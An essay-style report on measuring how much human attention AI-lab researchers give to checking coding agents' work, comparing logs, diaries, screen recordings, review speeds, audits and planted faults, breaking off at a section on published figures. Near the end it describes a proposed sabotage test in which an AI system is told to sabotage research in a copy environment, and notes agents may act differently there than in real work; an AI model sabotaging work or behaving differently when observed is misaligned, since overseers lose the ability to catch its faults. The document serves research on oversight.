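Jaspan and colleagues describe a Google system, InSession, that combines logs from more than 100 tools, including code editors, a code review tool and about 90 command-line programs.

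InSession first turns each use of a tool into an event with a time, a person and often a label for the piece of work, such as the number of a proposed code change. It separates an engineer's own actions, such as clicking a button, from actions that software takes on her behalf, such as a nightly job.

InSession then groups the engineer's own actions into sessions. An action joins the current session if it happened on the same day, within ten minutes of the previous action, and on the same piece of work. Otherwise it starts a new session. If the engineer looks something up between two spells of work on the same change, InSession merges the lookup and both spells into one session.

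Finally, InSession measures each session from its first action to its last and adds up the time for each type of session. A session counts as coding if the user saves a file. A session in the code review tool counts as reviewing if the user is the official reviewer and the change is still open.

The ten-minute rule can undercount or overcount reviewing time. An engineer might open a colleague's change at 10:00, click at 10:04 and 10:12, and then read without touching the mouse until she writes a comment at 10:25. InSession ends the session at 10:12 and starts another at 10:25, so it leaves out the 13 minutes she spent reading. But if she was on the phone from 10:04 to 10:12, those eight minutes still count as reviewing.

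Google later began recording when the code review window came to the front of the screen or went behind another window. This raised measured review activity by about two hours a week per engineer. Some of the extra time was probably silent reading, and some was probably time when the window was open but nobody was looking at it. Two hours is 5% of a 40-hour week, so if a company made a similar change between March and September, the change could completely hide the five-point fall in checking that a study might be trying to detect.

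### Comparing the logs with diaries

To test InSession, Jaspan and colleagues asked 25 engineers to keep a diary for one full working day. A researcher sorted the entries into activities, and the team compared them with the logs. They measured agreement with a score called PABAK (prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa), which runs from −1 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. When the only question is whether the engineer was doing a particular activity or not, the score is

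PABAK = 2 × (share of time on which diary and logs agree) − 1

so a score converts to a plain percentage by adding 1 and dividing by 2.

| Activity | PABAK | Time in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 0.84 | 92% |
| Reviewing code | 0.81 | 90.5% |
| Meetings | 0.74 | 87% |
| Looking things up while coding | 0.70 | 85% |
| Coding | 0.69 | 84.5% |
| All development work | 0.45 | 72.5% |

Jaspan and colleagues expected email and meetings to be the easiest activities to log, so they used the scores for those two as the standard for high agreement. They concluded that the figures for reviewing, coding and looking things up were acceptably accurate, but that the figure for all development work needed improvement.

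InSession's PABAK of 0.81 for reviewing is less impressive than it looks, because most people spend little of the day reviewing. If an engineer's diary contains 45 minutes of reviewing in an eight-hour day and the logs contain none, the two still agree on the other 435 minutes, or 90.6% of the day, which also gives a PABAK of 0.81. Ordinary kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, would give the empty log a score of zero. InSession does record plenty of reviewing, so it is certainly better than an empty log, but PABAK can't be used to tell how much better. For a study of time shares, it would be more useful to compare the total minutes of reviewing in the diaries and in the logs, but Jaspan and colleagues do not report these totals.

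The scores may also slightly overstate how well the diaries matched the logs. The 13 engineers with the worst matches reviewed their day with a researcher while looking at the logs, and the team recalculated the scores after any corrections. Some of the remaining mismatches came from tools that InSession didn't cover and from unscheduled meetings. Others arose because engineers did two things at once or forgot to write something down. Jaspan and colleagues sensibly treat neither the diaries nor the logs as the truth.

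Logs are most useful in large comparisons, where they can reveal differences too small for a diary study to detect. Google certifies engineers who have mastered the accepted style of a programming language, and Jaspan and colleagues used 104,947 reviews of C++ code to test whether certification saved reviewers time. Reviews took 4.5% less time when the code's author was certified.

*Using Logs Data to Identify When Software Engineers Experience Flow* describes an attempt to identify periods of focused work from the same logs. The researchers tested 480 versions of their measure against 97 days of diaries, and the best version scored 0.71. That figure is somewhat optimistic because they used the same diaries to choose the best version. They then compared the measure with survey answers from 13,383 engineers. People with more focused sessions reported focusing more often, but the total hours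 of logged focus did not predict their answers. In a smaller preliminary study, people who said they had been absorbed in their work and people who said they had not produced nearly identical logs. Careful checking and bored scrolling may be just as hard to tell apart in logs.

InSession's definition of reviewing, which dates from 2020, also fits work with agents badly. An engineer who has an agent write a change is normally the change's author, not its official reviewer, so the time she spends reading the agent's code would not count as reviewing. It might count as coding, or only as general development work, the lowest-scoring category.

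### Which window is in front

Active-window tracking covers programs that keep no log of their own. In *The Work Life of Developers* (2017), Meyer, Barton and colleagues monitored the computers of 20 developers at four companies for an average of 11 working days each. Every ten seconds, their software recorded the program in use and the title of its window, or "idle" if there had been no input in that time. About once an hour, it also prompted the developers to report what they had been doing.

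Turning window titles into activities took a lot of manual work. A script could sort some programs by keyword, but a text editor might contain code, a plan or a report, so Meyer and colleagues classified all the editor use and most of the websites by hand.

The developers spent 21.0% of the classified time on coding, 14.5% on email, 6.5% in planned meetings and 1.3% reviewing code. Another 12.0% went to remote desktop sessions, in which a developer operates a second computer through a window on the first. Meyer and colleagues could not match these sessions to any activity. If all of that time was spent coding, the total share for coding was 33%. An agent's terminal, the text window in which a researcher types instructions and reads replies, poses the same problem because the window's title may stay the same while she directs the agent, waits for it and checks what it did.

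The time with no input was an even larger gap. Developers' days averaged 8.4 hours from first input to last, but developers used the mouse or keyboard for only 4.3 of those hours. Meyer and colleagues used the hourly reports, which mentioned meetings and lunch, to explain some of the rest. They left the unexplained time out of their percentages. Pauses of two to fifteen minutes took up 10.5 minutes of every hour. Meyer and colleagues think many were interruptions or coffee breaks, but that people spent others reading or thinking. A researcher could do all of her checking in pauses like these.

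### Logs of agent sessions

An agent's session log contains every instruction the agent received and every action it took. It is therefore a good record of how people direct agents, but it shows little about how they check the agents' work.

METR (2026) used logs from 5,305 sessions to estimate how much time seven of its technical staff spent working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. It divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted every window in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted only once even if the person typed in several sessions, so running four agents at the same time did not multiply anyone's hours.

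A researcher might write instructions from 9:00 to 9:08, read the agent's code from 9:10 to 9:30, type a one-word approval at 9:31 and go back to drafting a paper. She has spent about 29 minutes on the agent. METR's method counts 20 minutes, from the ten-minute windows that start at 9:00 and 9:30. That total is tolerably close, but it leaves out all the time she spent checking the code and includes about nine minutes she spent on her paper.

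To estimate how much time AI had saved, METR compared the time people spent on tasks, measured in ten-minute windows, with an AI model's estimate of how long the same tasks would have taken by hand. The estimated speedup ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person, and METR regards it as a soft upper limit on the true gain. METR checked the model's estimates against 34 human estimates but did not test the ten-minute windows. If people did a lot of silent reading, the windows undercounted their time and made the saving look larger.

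One agent can also start another and send it instructions, which may look the same in the log as messages from a person. METR found no obvious mistakes when it checked 100 messages from its most advanced user, but the problem will probably grow as agents manage more agents.

Session logs are much more reliable than diaries for counting agent-hours. METR used them to calculate that its heaviest user had at least 2.3 main agents running at once on an average active day, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

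Agent companies can collect such logs on a large scale. Anthropic has analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people, and reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. With so many people, there is almost no random error. But users might be paying close attention for those 20 hours or leaving an agent running on a second screen, and collecting more of the same data won't show which.

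Outsiders usually cannot see session logs, so they have to work from finished code. Epoch AI estimated how many hours engineers worked on the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from proposed changes and the times at which people saved versions of them. It spread each change's hours evenly over the days on which people contributed to it, and acknowledges that it had no record of actual hours to test this against.

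### Screen recordings from METR's trial

A screen recording can at least show whether an agent's code was on display and whether the person scrolled through it. In METR's early-2025 trial, which found that developers misjudged how AI affected their speed, most participants recorded their screens. Becker and colleagues had people with programming experience label 128 of the recordings, totaling 143 hours. The labels were accurate to about ten seconds and used 27 categories, including writing a prompt, waiting for the AI and reading what it produced.

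Becker and colleagues then removed recordings with long broken stretches, those whose length differed by more than 20% from the time the developer reported, and those in which the developer used AI when they weren't allowed to. This left 74 recordings, or 84 hours.

When developers could use AI, they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. Compared with when they worked without AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a somewhat larger share idle, with no activity on the screen.

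The 9% is only a rough measure of time spent checking. It includes correcting, because labellers used the same broad category when a developer tidied up code the AI had written. It also leaves out some checking, because running tests counted as testing, whoever had written the code, and looking through a list of changes could count as version control. The true share might have been 5% or 15%.

The sample wasn't typical either. Labellers started with the shortest recordings, and many developers didn't record the small changes they made after a colleague's review. The recordings also covered programming tasks rather than whole days, so they contain few meetings. Agents now run for much longer than the tools of early 2025 did, so the figure for time spent waiting is out of date.

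Even at this level of detail, the labellers sometimes had to guess. They had separate labels for developers who seemed to be thinking and developers who seemed to have left the desk, but the recording shows a still screen in both cases.

### Can AI models label the recordings?

Labelling takes so long that Becker and colleagues labelled only 29% of the hours developers worked in the trial. The time-tracking metric that Chan and colleagues propose depends on AI doing the labelling. So far, published tests of AI labelling have mostly used simpler material than a researcher's working day.

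*ViBR* (2026) describes a system that reproduces software bugs from recordings of an app in use. On 75 recordings, it divided the video into separate actions with up to 87% precision (the share of the actions it found that were real) and 85% recall (the share of real actions that it found). *The Invisible Mentor* (2025) compared a model's labels with human annotations of 25 recorded spreadsheet sessions. The model had to recognize single operations, such as inserting a row or editing a formula, which all leave a visible result on the screen.

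*SERUM* (2026) comes closer to what a study of working time needs, because its model labels both the activity and the intention behind it. The recordings were public YouTube videos, and five members of the researchers' lab rated the labels for 26 of them. The researchers admit that this small in-house group may have been too generous. A stricter test would have people label the videos before seeing the model's labels, and would ask the person in each recording what they were trying to do.

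One result from wearable cameras is less encouraging. *Reducing Annotation Burden in Physical Activity Research Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested how well models could judge from single images how physically active the wearer was, in two studies with more than 100 participants each. No model met the standard required of trained human annotators. This is weak evidence about what models can do now, because they have improved a great deal since then and a sequence of images contains more information than a single image.

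Today's models can probably identify what is on a researcher's screen quite well, but the screen looks the same whether she is checking an agent's work or just waiting.

Labelling errors also distort trends. Suppose a model recognizes 85% of checking time and wrongly labels 5% of all other time as checking. A true share of 20% in March would be measured as 21%, and a true share of 15% in September as 17%. The study would report a four-point fall instead of five, an error that researchers could correct using a validation sample. The distortion is greater if the company switches to a new model between March and September. If the new model wrongly labels 10% of other time as checking, the September figure will also be 21%, and the study will show no fall.

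### What hospitals learned from their logs

Doctors' computer use provides a second test of the method. Certified electronic health record systems in the United States must log who views or changes a patient's record, and researchers use these logs to estimate how long doctors spend on these tasks. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviewed 102 such studies published over two and a half years.

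The studies used different limits for how long a person can go without clicking and still count as active. The software company Epic sets the limit at five seconds. Its competitor Cerner allows up to 45 seconds between actions, or counts a whole minute if it contains enough typing, clicking or mouse movement. Researchers who made their own measures chose limits of up to five minutes.

The limit on how long a gap between clicks counts as active time can greatly change the total. If a doctor clicks on a test result, reads it for 40 seconds, clicks on a long note, reads that for three minutes and clicks again, a five-second limit gives her no active time. A 45-second limit gives her 40 seconds, and a five-minute limit gives her all three minutes and 40 seconds. In 17 of the 102 articles, researchers warned that the logs might undercount time, for example because people read patients' records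 without clicking. In six, they warned that the logs might overcount it. An AI company that used a short limit would miss far more of its researchers' reading than their typing, so it would especially underestimate the time they spend checking.

Only eight of the 102 articles reported testing their measures, mostly against people's own reports or other records. Cerner's method was tested against observers who watched 337 clinicians in five health systems, but Rule and colleagues note that the results were never published. Of the 58 articles that measured active time, 24 didn't explain how they defined it.

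Published comparisons of logs with observers are more encouraging for simple events. In *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool*, observers timed 101 patient visits. The times they recorded for staff checking patients in, logging on and logging off differed little from the logs on average, though individual times varied more. The logs captured all of these events, while the observers recorded the doctor's login in only about three quarters of visits. This supports using logs to find out when someone opened or closed a program, but it provides no evidence about what they did in between.

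Observers and logs can also cover different parts of the day. In *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, observers followed emergency doctors during their shifts, and logs recorded the doctors' work on patient records for up to 48 hours afterwards. An AI company could similarly observe researchers during the workday and use logs to record when they check on their agents late at night.

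### When work leaves the editor

Some recent studies compare what developers do with what they report. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed two years of logs from 800 users of JetBrains code editors, half of whom had become regular users of the company's AI assistant. Between October 2022 and October 2024, the number of characters the AI users typed per month rose on average by 587 each month, compared with 75 for the others. Their monthly deletions rose by 102 each month, compared with about 8 for the others.

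Developers in a survey reported less change than the logs showed. Of the 62 surveyed, half said AI had not changed how often they edited their code, and 53% said it had not changed how often they switched between tasks. But the logs covered different people, so the difference doesn't prove that anyone misjudged their own work. The comparison group in the logs may also have used AI, because Sergeyuk and colleagues excluded only people who had used JetBrains' own assistant, and ChatGPT was the most popular tool in their survey.

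Some apparent contradictions between the survey and the logs arise because they measure different things. In the survey, 57% said they now spent less time coding, while the AI users in the logs typed more. Both can be true, because a character count doesn't measure hours. The logs can also miss checking. One developer said in an interview that they triple-checked anything AI had written, but Sergeyuk and colleagues counted typing, deleting, pasting, debugging and switches back to the editor, so someone could read the same code three times without affecting any of these measures.

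Agents make software records of working time much harder to interpret. A researcher might spend three hours a day in her code editor in March and, by September, spend those three hours in an agent's terminal, giving instructions and reading the changes it makes. A plug-in in the editor would record a fall from three hours to zero, although she works as long as before and may be checking more code.

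Logs can also overstate how much she worked on a task. If the agent works under her account, the logs may record its saved files and commands as her actions. A system with a ten-minute rule could then join them into one unbroken session and record eight hours of coding on a day she spent in meetings. InSession separates a person's actions from those taken on her behalf, which would prevent this error, but only if every tool can distinguish the two.

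Complete records are hard to get even within one company. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,989 engineers whose employer gave them GitHub Copilot. The researchers considered using records of how often engineers accepted Copilot's suggestions, but could not reliably obtain them for everyone.

A company can show these problems by reporting how much of the working day its records leave unexplained. If the records for March classify 15% of the day as checking and leave 10% unexplained, the true share of checking could be anywhere from 15% to 25%, even if every label is right. If the September figures are 12% and 25%, the true share is between 12% and 37%. Checking might have halved or more than doubled, but a chart of the classified time alone would show a modest decline.

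A few random prompts could narrow that range if the company sent most of them during the unexplained time. Meyer and colleagues similarly used hourly questions to find out which idle periods had been meetings.

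## What level of detail would show that oversight is being crowded out?

Even if a company could combine prompts, diaries and logs to measure exactly what share of the week its researchers spend checking agents' work, it couldn't tell from that share whether other work is crowding out the checking. It would also need to know how much work there was to check.

The table below is for a researcher who works eight hours a day. The September machine time matches OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday. The March machine time and both checking times are hypothetical.

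| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours per day | 6.4 | 24.8 |
| Time spent checking | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Share of the day spent checking | 12.5% | 25% |
| Checking per agent-hour | 9.4 minutes | 4.8 minutes |

Her employer could truthfully report that she checks twice as much as before, but each agent-hour gets about half the attention. A simple formula connects the last two rows:

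checking per agent-hour = 60 minutes × share of time spent checking / agent-hours per human hour

For September, that is 60 × 0.25 / 3.1 = 4.8 minutes. Checking her agents' work at the March rate would take her almost four hours a day. At that rate, she could not keep up with more than about 51 agent-hours a day, even if she did nothing but check.

This ratio will therefore inevitably fall somewhat as companies run more agents, so a decline alone doesn't prove crowding out. The company also has to find out which work got less attention, whether more faults got through, and what people spent that time on instead.

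### Time per change

The company first has to measure checking separately from the rest of supervision. If a researcher supervises for 40% of her week in each of two months, but checking falls from 20% to 8% while directing and waiting grow, the supervision total won't show the change. Asking researchers at random times what they are doing is the best way to separate these activities, because session logs mostly capture directing.

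Dividing checking time by agent-hours, which session logs record, shows whether checking keeps pace with agent use. For code, dividing by accepted changes, meaning those that enter the shared codebase, is more relevant because an agent can run all night and produce nothing that anyone uses. Agent-hours are still useful for measuring oversight of the actions agents take while working, including in work that the researcher later discards.

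Suppose the researcher in the table accepted 4 changes a day in March and 10 in September. Her checking time per change fell from 15 minutes to 12, a much smaller decline than in her checking time per agent-hour. But if the average change also grew from 50 lines to 120, she went from reading 200 lines an hour to reading 600. A company that counts changes should therefore also record their size.

### How reading speed affects the faults people find

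A common recommendation in software engineering is to review no more than 200 lines of code an hour. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analyzed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had reviewed their own work. Review speed affected the share of defects they removed, even after accounting for each developer's ability. Reviews at 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects.

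AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes 2,500 reviews at Cisco, analyzed by the company that sold Cisco its review software. It puts the limit on review speed at 400 to 500 lines an hour and suggests that anyone going faster than 1,000 probably isn't looking at the code.

*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) describes an organisation where developers reviewed their own code at over 700 lines an hour and found 14% of the defects, while colleagues inspecting code at a little over 200 lines an hour found 68%. Speed can't explain all of that gap, because people also tend to overlook their own mistakes. A researcher who reads an agent's code is somewhere between an author and a colleague, since she didn't write the code but did decide what it should do.

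*Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) collects older results, including a set by Russell with an awkward implication for companies. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Lines read per hour | Errors found per 1,000 lines | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 37 | 5.6 |
| 450 | 15 | 6.8 |
| 750 | 8 | 6.0 |

Reviewers who read five times as fast found about as many errors per hour, but 78% fewer per line. A company that judged its reviewers by errors found per hour would not notice that they were missing far more errors as they sped up.

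The evidence is mixed. Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, examined inspections of code, designs and other documents at NASA. Inspections that kept to the recommended number of pages per hour found 13.8 defects on average, and the rest found 6.5. In the data from 1995 onwards, however, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, which did not differ significantly. Inspections at the recommended rate also found fewer defects per hour of effort, which fits Russell's figures.

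Finding faults can also slow a review down, because the reviewer stops to describe each one. And nearly all of this research concerns code that people wrote. A rate of 200 lines an hour is therefore not a reliable pass mark for checking agents' work, but a team whose reading speed triples in six months is probably missing more faults than it used to.

Review tools don't record reading speed, so *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) estimated it from the time between a change's submission and its approval, and called a review hasty if the estimate exceeded 200 lines an hour. Every review this rule flags was fast. But if a change waits all weekend and then gets a 30-second glance on Monday, the rule counts the review as slow and careful. Records of which window was in front on the reviewer's screen would catch many of these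 cases.

### Work that nobody opened

A researcher who averages 12 minutes reviewing each change may have spent about that long on every one, or she may have spent 36 minutes on a third of them and never opened the rest. Tool logs can distinguish these cases by recording whether anyone opened a change before it was merged.

The share of code changes that nobody opened is probably the most trustworthy log-based measure, because its main error is to undercount the changes that went unread. Researchers can open a change without reading it, so the share that went unread is at least as large as the share that went unopened. This holds only if the logs cover every place where a researcher might read the code, including the agent's own terminal.

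An approval is poor evidence that someone read the change. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a small financial technology company, relied on the two engineers' own accounts of whether they read every changed line, because the company's records could not show it. Many changes don't even have an approval. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the agent-written changes it examined.

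Skipping review seems to let more bugs through. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites a study by Bavota and Russo in which unreviewed changes were more than twice as likely to introduce bugs. But reviewing every change doesn't guarantee good code. McIntosh and colleagues found that in one release of Qt, a large open-source toolkit for building applications, every change had been reviewed in 87% of the components that later turned out to have defects, almost the same share as among all components (90%). So a company could report that people had opened 100% of its agents' work and still have a serious problem.

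### Long stretches and overloaded reviewers

Two hours of checking could be two careful sessions or thirty four-minute glances. Some faults are visible in a few lines, but finding others requires holding several files in mind at once, which is hard to do in four minutes. Window records can show how long each unbroken stretch of checking lasts, so a study could usefully report the share of checking time spent in stretches of at least 20 minutes, though that cutoff is a guess.

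Very long stretches may be a problem too. AgileConnection advises stopping after 60 to 90 minutes because concentration fades. But at NASA, an average of 23.6 defects were found in meetings of more than two hours, compared with 7.1 in shorter ones. Only 36 of 680 meetings lasted that long, and Shull and Seaman suspected that the long ones were unusual in other ways.

How checking is spread across a team also matters. Suppose each of ten researchers checks for an hour a day in March. In September, six still check for an hour, two check for two hours, and two have stopped. The mean and median are both still one hour, so the summary figures that Chan and colleagues recommend for time shares would not change. But if the two who stopped run most of the team's agents, much of the agents' work may now go unchecked. To find out, the company has to match each person's checking time to the agents it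 covered. Thirty prompts are far too few to do this for an individual, so the data has to come from logs.

The two researchers who took on extra checking may also do it less well. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. Longer reviews were more likely to catch the defect, while developers who had done more reviews were less likely to catch it. The study recommends balancing the review load to avoid fatigue.

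### How an average can hide what matters most

Suppose a team's agents produce 100 changes a week. Ten are high-stakes, such as changes to the code that determines whether a new model passes its safety tests. The other 90 are routine. The team has 15 hours a week for checking, and the table shows three ways it could use that time or leave it unused.

| | March | September, version A | September, version B |
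|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per high-stakes change | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Minutes per routine change | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Total checking per week | 15 hours | 15 hours | 7.5 hours |
| Average per change | 9 minutes | 9 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Changes nobody opened | 0% | 10% | 90% |

In version A, nobody checks the high-stakes work any more, yet the total and the average are the same as in March. This could easily happen without anyone deciding on it, because high-stakes changes take 45 minutes of hard reading and a tired reviewer with a gap between meetings will pick something shorter. Version B looks much worse on every summary figure, but the work that could do the most damage gets as much attention as before.

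So a company can't interpret any of these measures unless it reports them separately for high-stakes and routine work. Teams seem to treat the two differently. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, in projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests got no review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes.

A written rule should define what counts as high-stakes before anyone reviews the work, or reviewers will be tempted to relabel work they skipped as low-stakes. For code, the rule can mostly be based on which part of the system a change affects. Decisions are harder to classify. Chan and colleagues propose asking researchers about AI's role in decisions such as launching a training run or deploying a model, including whether people adopted an AI recommendation without significant changes and what oversight they exercised over it. A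 company could add these questions to the form people already fill in to approve a training run. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

Random prompts require many answers at this level of detail. If the share of researchers' time spent checking high-stakes work falls from 4% to 2%, a study needs about 1,140 independent answers in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, and more if each person gives several answers. Tool logs, which cover every change, are much better suited to this level of detail.

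| Level of detail | What it reveals | Best source | What it can still hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time on supervision | Whether agents take up more of the day | Prompts or diaries | Checking replaced by directing or waiting |
| Share of time on checking | Whether people check more or less | Prompts, or diaries that ask about short checks | Growth in agents' work |
| Checking per agent-hour | Whether checking keeps pace with the machines | Prompts plus session logs | Machine time that produced nothing |
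| Checking per accepted change, and lines read per hour | How closely people read what they accept | Review-tool and window logs | Changes that got no attention |
| Share of outputs nobody opened | The minimum that went unread | Tool logs | Skimming |
| Length of unbroken checking | Whether people have time for hard problems | Window logs | Who does the checking |
| Spread across people | Overloaded reviewers and unchecked agents | Logs matched to each person's agents | Which work gets the attention |
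| All of these, split by stakes | Whether dangerous work still gets checked | A written rule, plus approval forms | Whether the checking finds anything |

If a company can publish only two of these figures, it should publish the share of high-stakes outputs that nobody opened and how long people spent checking each one they opened.

### Could less checking be sensible?

Even a sharp fall in human checking of high-stakes work might be harmless if agents make fewer mistakes or automated reviewers catch them. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents now supersede human inspection. It cites research at Microsoft which concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs", at least not deep logic errors, and mainly help to spread knowledge and keep code easy to maintain. If that is right, a company that cuts human review loses little protection.

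Yang, He and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this view in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026). They collected bugs that people had found and fixed in 98 open-source projects, traced each one to the change that introduced it, and had AI agents review that change without telling them it contained a bug. The best agent identified the bug in one of its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for the best result from a model released five months earlier. It also caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had noticed only after the code was merged, so it would have stopped most of the known bugs that got past human reviewers.

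The agents' scores fell by up to 25.5% on private code from a large company, partly because finding the bugs there more often required knowledge of the wider project. The agents also did worse on large changes and on bugs that could be found only by looking beyond the changed lines, and some were misled by descriptions of what a change did. These conditions matter most here because an AI company's research code is private and often complex. The test also couldn't include bugs that nobody has found. Yang and colleagues advise companies to match both human and automated review to the complexity of the change.

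More reliable agents may also make people worse at checking. Psychologists have studied this in pilots and others who monitor reliable machines. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that both experts and novices become complacent, and that people detected more failures when a system was less reliable. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that people get worse at spotting rare signals the longer they watch. Someone who has been supervising passively may also struggle to work out the cause of a failure, according to *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026). Reading code is more active than watching instruments, so the effect may be weaker for AI researchers, but it probably doesn't disappear.

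A hypothetical example shows how these effects combine. In March, a team's agents make 100 changes a week, and 10% of them contain a fault. Reviewers catch 60% of the faulty changes, so 4 get through. By September, only 5% of changes contain a fault, but the agents make 400 a week. Reviewers, who now seldom see a fault, catch only 40% of the faulty changes, so 12 of the 20 get through.

The share of changes with an undetected fault fell from 4% to 3%, even though the number of such changes tripled. Reporting only the share would make September look like an improvement.

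An automated reviewer could reverse that conclusion. If it caught 64.2% of the faults that people missed, about 4 would get through, the same as in March, even though each change would get far less human attention. If it caught 40%, about 7 would get through. Measurements of working time would be the same in both cases, so the company needs to measure faults directly.

### Tracing faults back to the review they had

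Counting the faults that reviewers find is not enough, because a low count can mean either good code or careless review. At Cisco, reviewers found hardly any defects in code that authors had annotated beforehand. Either the authors had noticed and fixed their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes had led the reviewers to check only what the authors pointed out. The company that ran the study read 300 of these reviews and favored the first explanation. Agents usually attach a summary to their work, so the same doubt applies whenever a review of an agent's code finds few faults.

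Chan and colleagues propose a companion metric, "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", which also counts the defects that surface after review. The company would sample data analyses and logs of monitored training runs as well as code, and record what kind of human review each item had, how much AI helped with it and how severe any defects were. It would then compare defect rates between work that people reviewed closely and work they barely looked at.

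Chan and colleagues expect this to be the most laborious of their measures of oversight. They also note that companies may define human review differently, so that a quick glance at one company counts the same as a detailed audit at another. Recording the minutes spent reviewing each change and the lines reviewed per hour would help, because a company could then sort its outputs by how closely someone read them rather than by whether someone clicked "approve".

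Yang and colleagues linked each bug to its origin by looking up who had last edited the lines that people changed to fix it. The method is imprecise, since the last edit may have been harmless cleanup. An AI model that checked 1,168 of these links rejected more than a third.

Comparing fault rates in carefully reviewed and unreviewed work can also mislead, because people don't choose what to review at random. Suppose 20% of risky changes contain a fault, and careful review catches half of these faults, leaving 10% of the changes faulty. Only 2% of routine changes contain a fault, and nobody reviews them. The carefully reviewed work then has five times the fault rate of the unreviewed work, so review appears to do harm.

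The bias can also go the other way. McIntosh and colleagues estimated that components with little participation in review had up to five additional defects after release. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, reanalyzed the Qt data, added data from Google Chrome, and found that the results depended heavily on which variables the model included. Models without review measures fit just as well or better. Changes that nobody discussed tended to be in files that had already had many defects, so neglected review may have been more a sign of defect-prone code than a cause of defects.

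Random audits avoid most of this. Each month, someone who had no part in the original review would examine a random sample of merged changes, spending the same amount of time on each whether or not anyone had looked at it before. Because the depth of the audit stays constant, a rise in the fault rate would mean that more faults were getting through, not just that people were looking harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 8%, the company would have to audit about 550 changes in each period. At half an hour each, that is 275 hours of skilled work.

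Companies that rely on faults discovered in ordinary use must also allow the same amount of time for faults from each period to surface. McIntosh and colleagues counted fixes in the six months after each release. If a company compares March with September at the end of October, faults from March will have had seven months to surface and those from September only one.

### Planting errors on purpose

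An audit can find only the faults that the auditor notices. If the company plants faults itself, it knows exactly how many there were.

Software researchers have long used this technique. Shape of Code's *the empirical investigation of perspective based reading data analysis* (2015) describes an experiment in which people reviewed two NASA specifications and two simpler documents, all seeded with faults. The analysis counted false alarms as well as faults found, which matters because a reviewer could catch every fault by objecting to everything.

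An AI company could insert a known fault into a small number of agents' changes, such as a data filter that drops negative numbers, and record whether anyone caught it. A separate person would keep a list of the planted faults and block those changes from merging. If reviewers caught 70% of the planted faults in March, the company would need to plant about 90 in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%.

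Chan and colleagues suggest a tougher version, in which the company instructs an AI system to sabotage research in a copy of the working environment and reports the percentage of attempts that the company's oversight catches. This tests people, automated reviewers and monitoring systems together. If automated reviewers have made up for the loss of human attention, the percentage caught should hold steady as people spend less time checking. The test would not measure how often agents attempt sabotage without instructions, and agents may behave differently in a copy than in real work.

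The planted faults have to resemble the ones agents really make, or the test won't show how well reviewers catch real faults. They also have to be rare. If one change in ten contains a planted fault while one in a hundred contains a real one, reviewers will be more alert than usual, and the test will overstate how much they normally catch.

### Which patterns would count as crowding out

Crowding out is the best explanation when people spend less time checking each high-stakes output, they catch a smaller share of planted faults, and the missing time has gone to other work. For example, checking might fall from 45 minutes per high-stakes change to 20, while the share of planted faults caught falls from 70% to 50%. Over the same months, prompts might show that directing agents has grown from 15% of the week to 30%, and researchers might say they skipped reviews to meet deadlines.

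Other patterns have different explanations:

- If checking per change falls but the share of planted faults caught stays the same, and audits find no more faults than before, the company has probably made its checking more efficient or automated it successfully.
- If people stop opening routine changes but check high-stakes ones as closely as ever, they are setting priorities. Audits of the routine work can test whether they chose well.
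- If checking time falls in proportion to the agents' output, there is simply less to check.
- If people spend as long as before on each change but catch fewer planted faults, something is wrong with oversight, but lack of time isn't the cause. They may be tired or complacent, or may no longer know the code well enough.
- If audits find more faults although checking time and the share of planted faults caught are both steady, the agents are probably making more mistakes, and the company needs more checking than it did before.

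A fall in checking per agent-hour shows that each hour of agent work is getting less attention, but the company can't tell whether its oversight has become worse unless someone has measured the faults.

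## What do the figures published so far show?

Most of the figures OpenAI and Anthropic have published about their own research are about the agents, not the hours people spend checking them. The companies log what agents do, so in August they could look up how much work agents had done in January. They could look up how people had spent their time in January only if someone had recorded it then.

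### How long the agents run

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that agents and chatbots wrote 56 times as much text for the median user in the company's research department in June 2026 as in November 2025, measured in tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The amount rose 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold even in the legal department.

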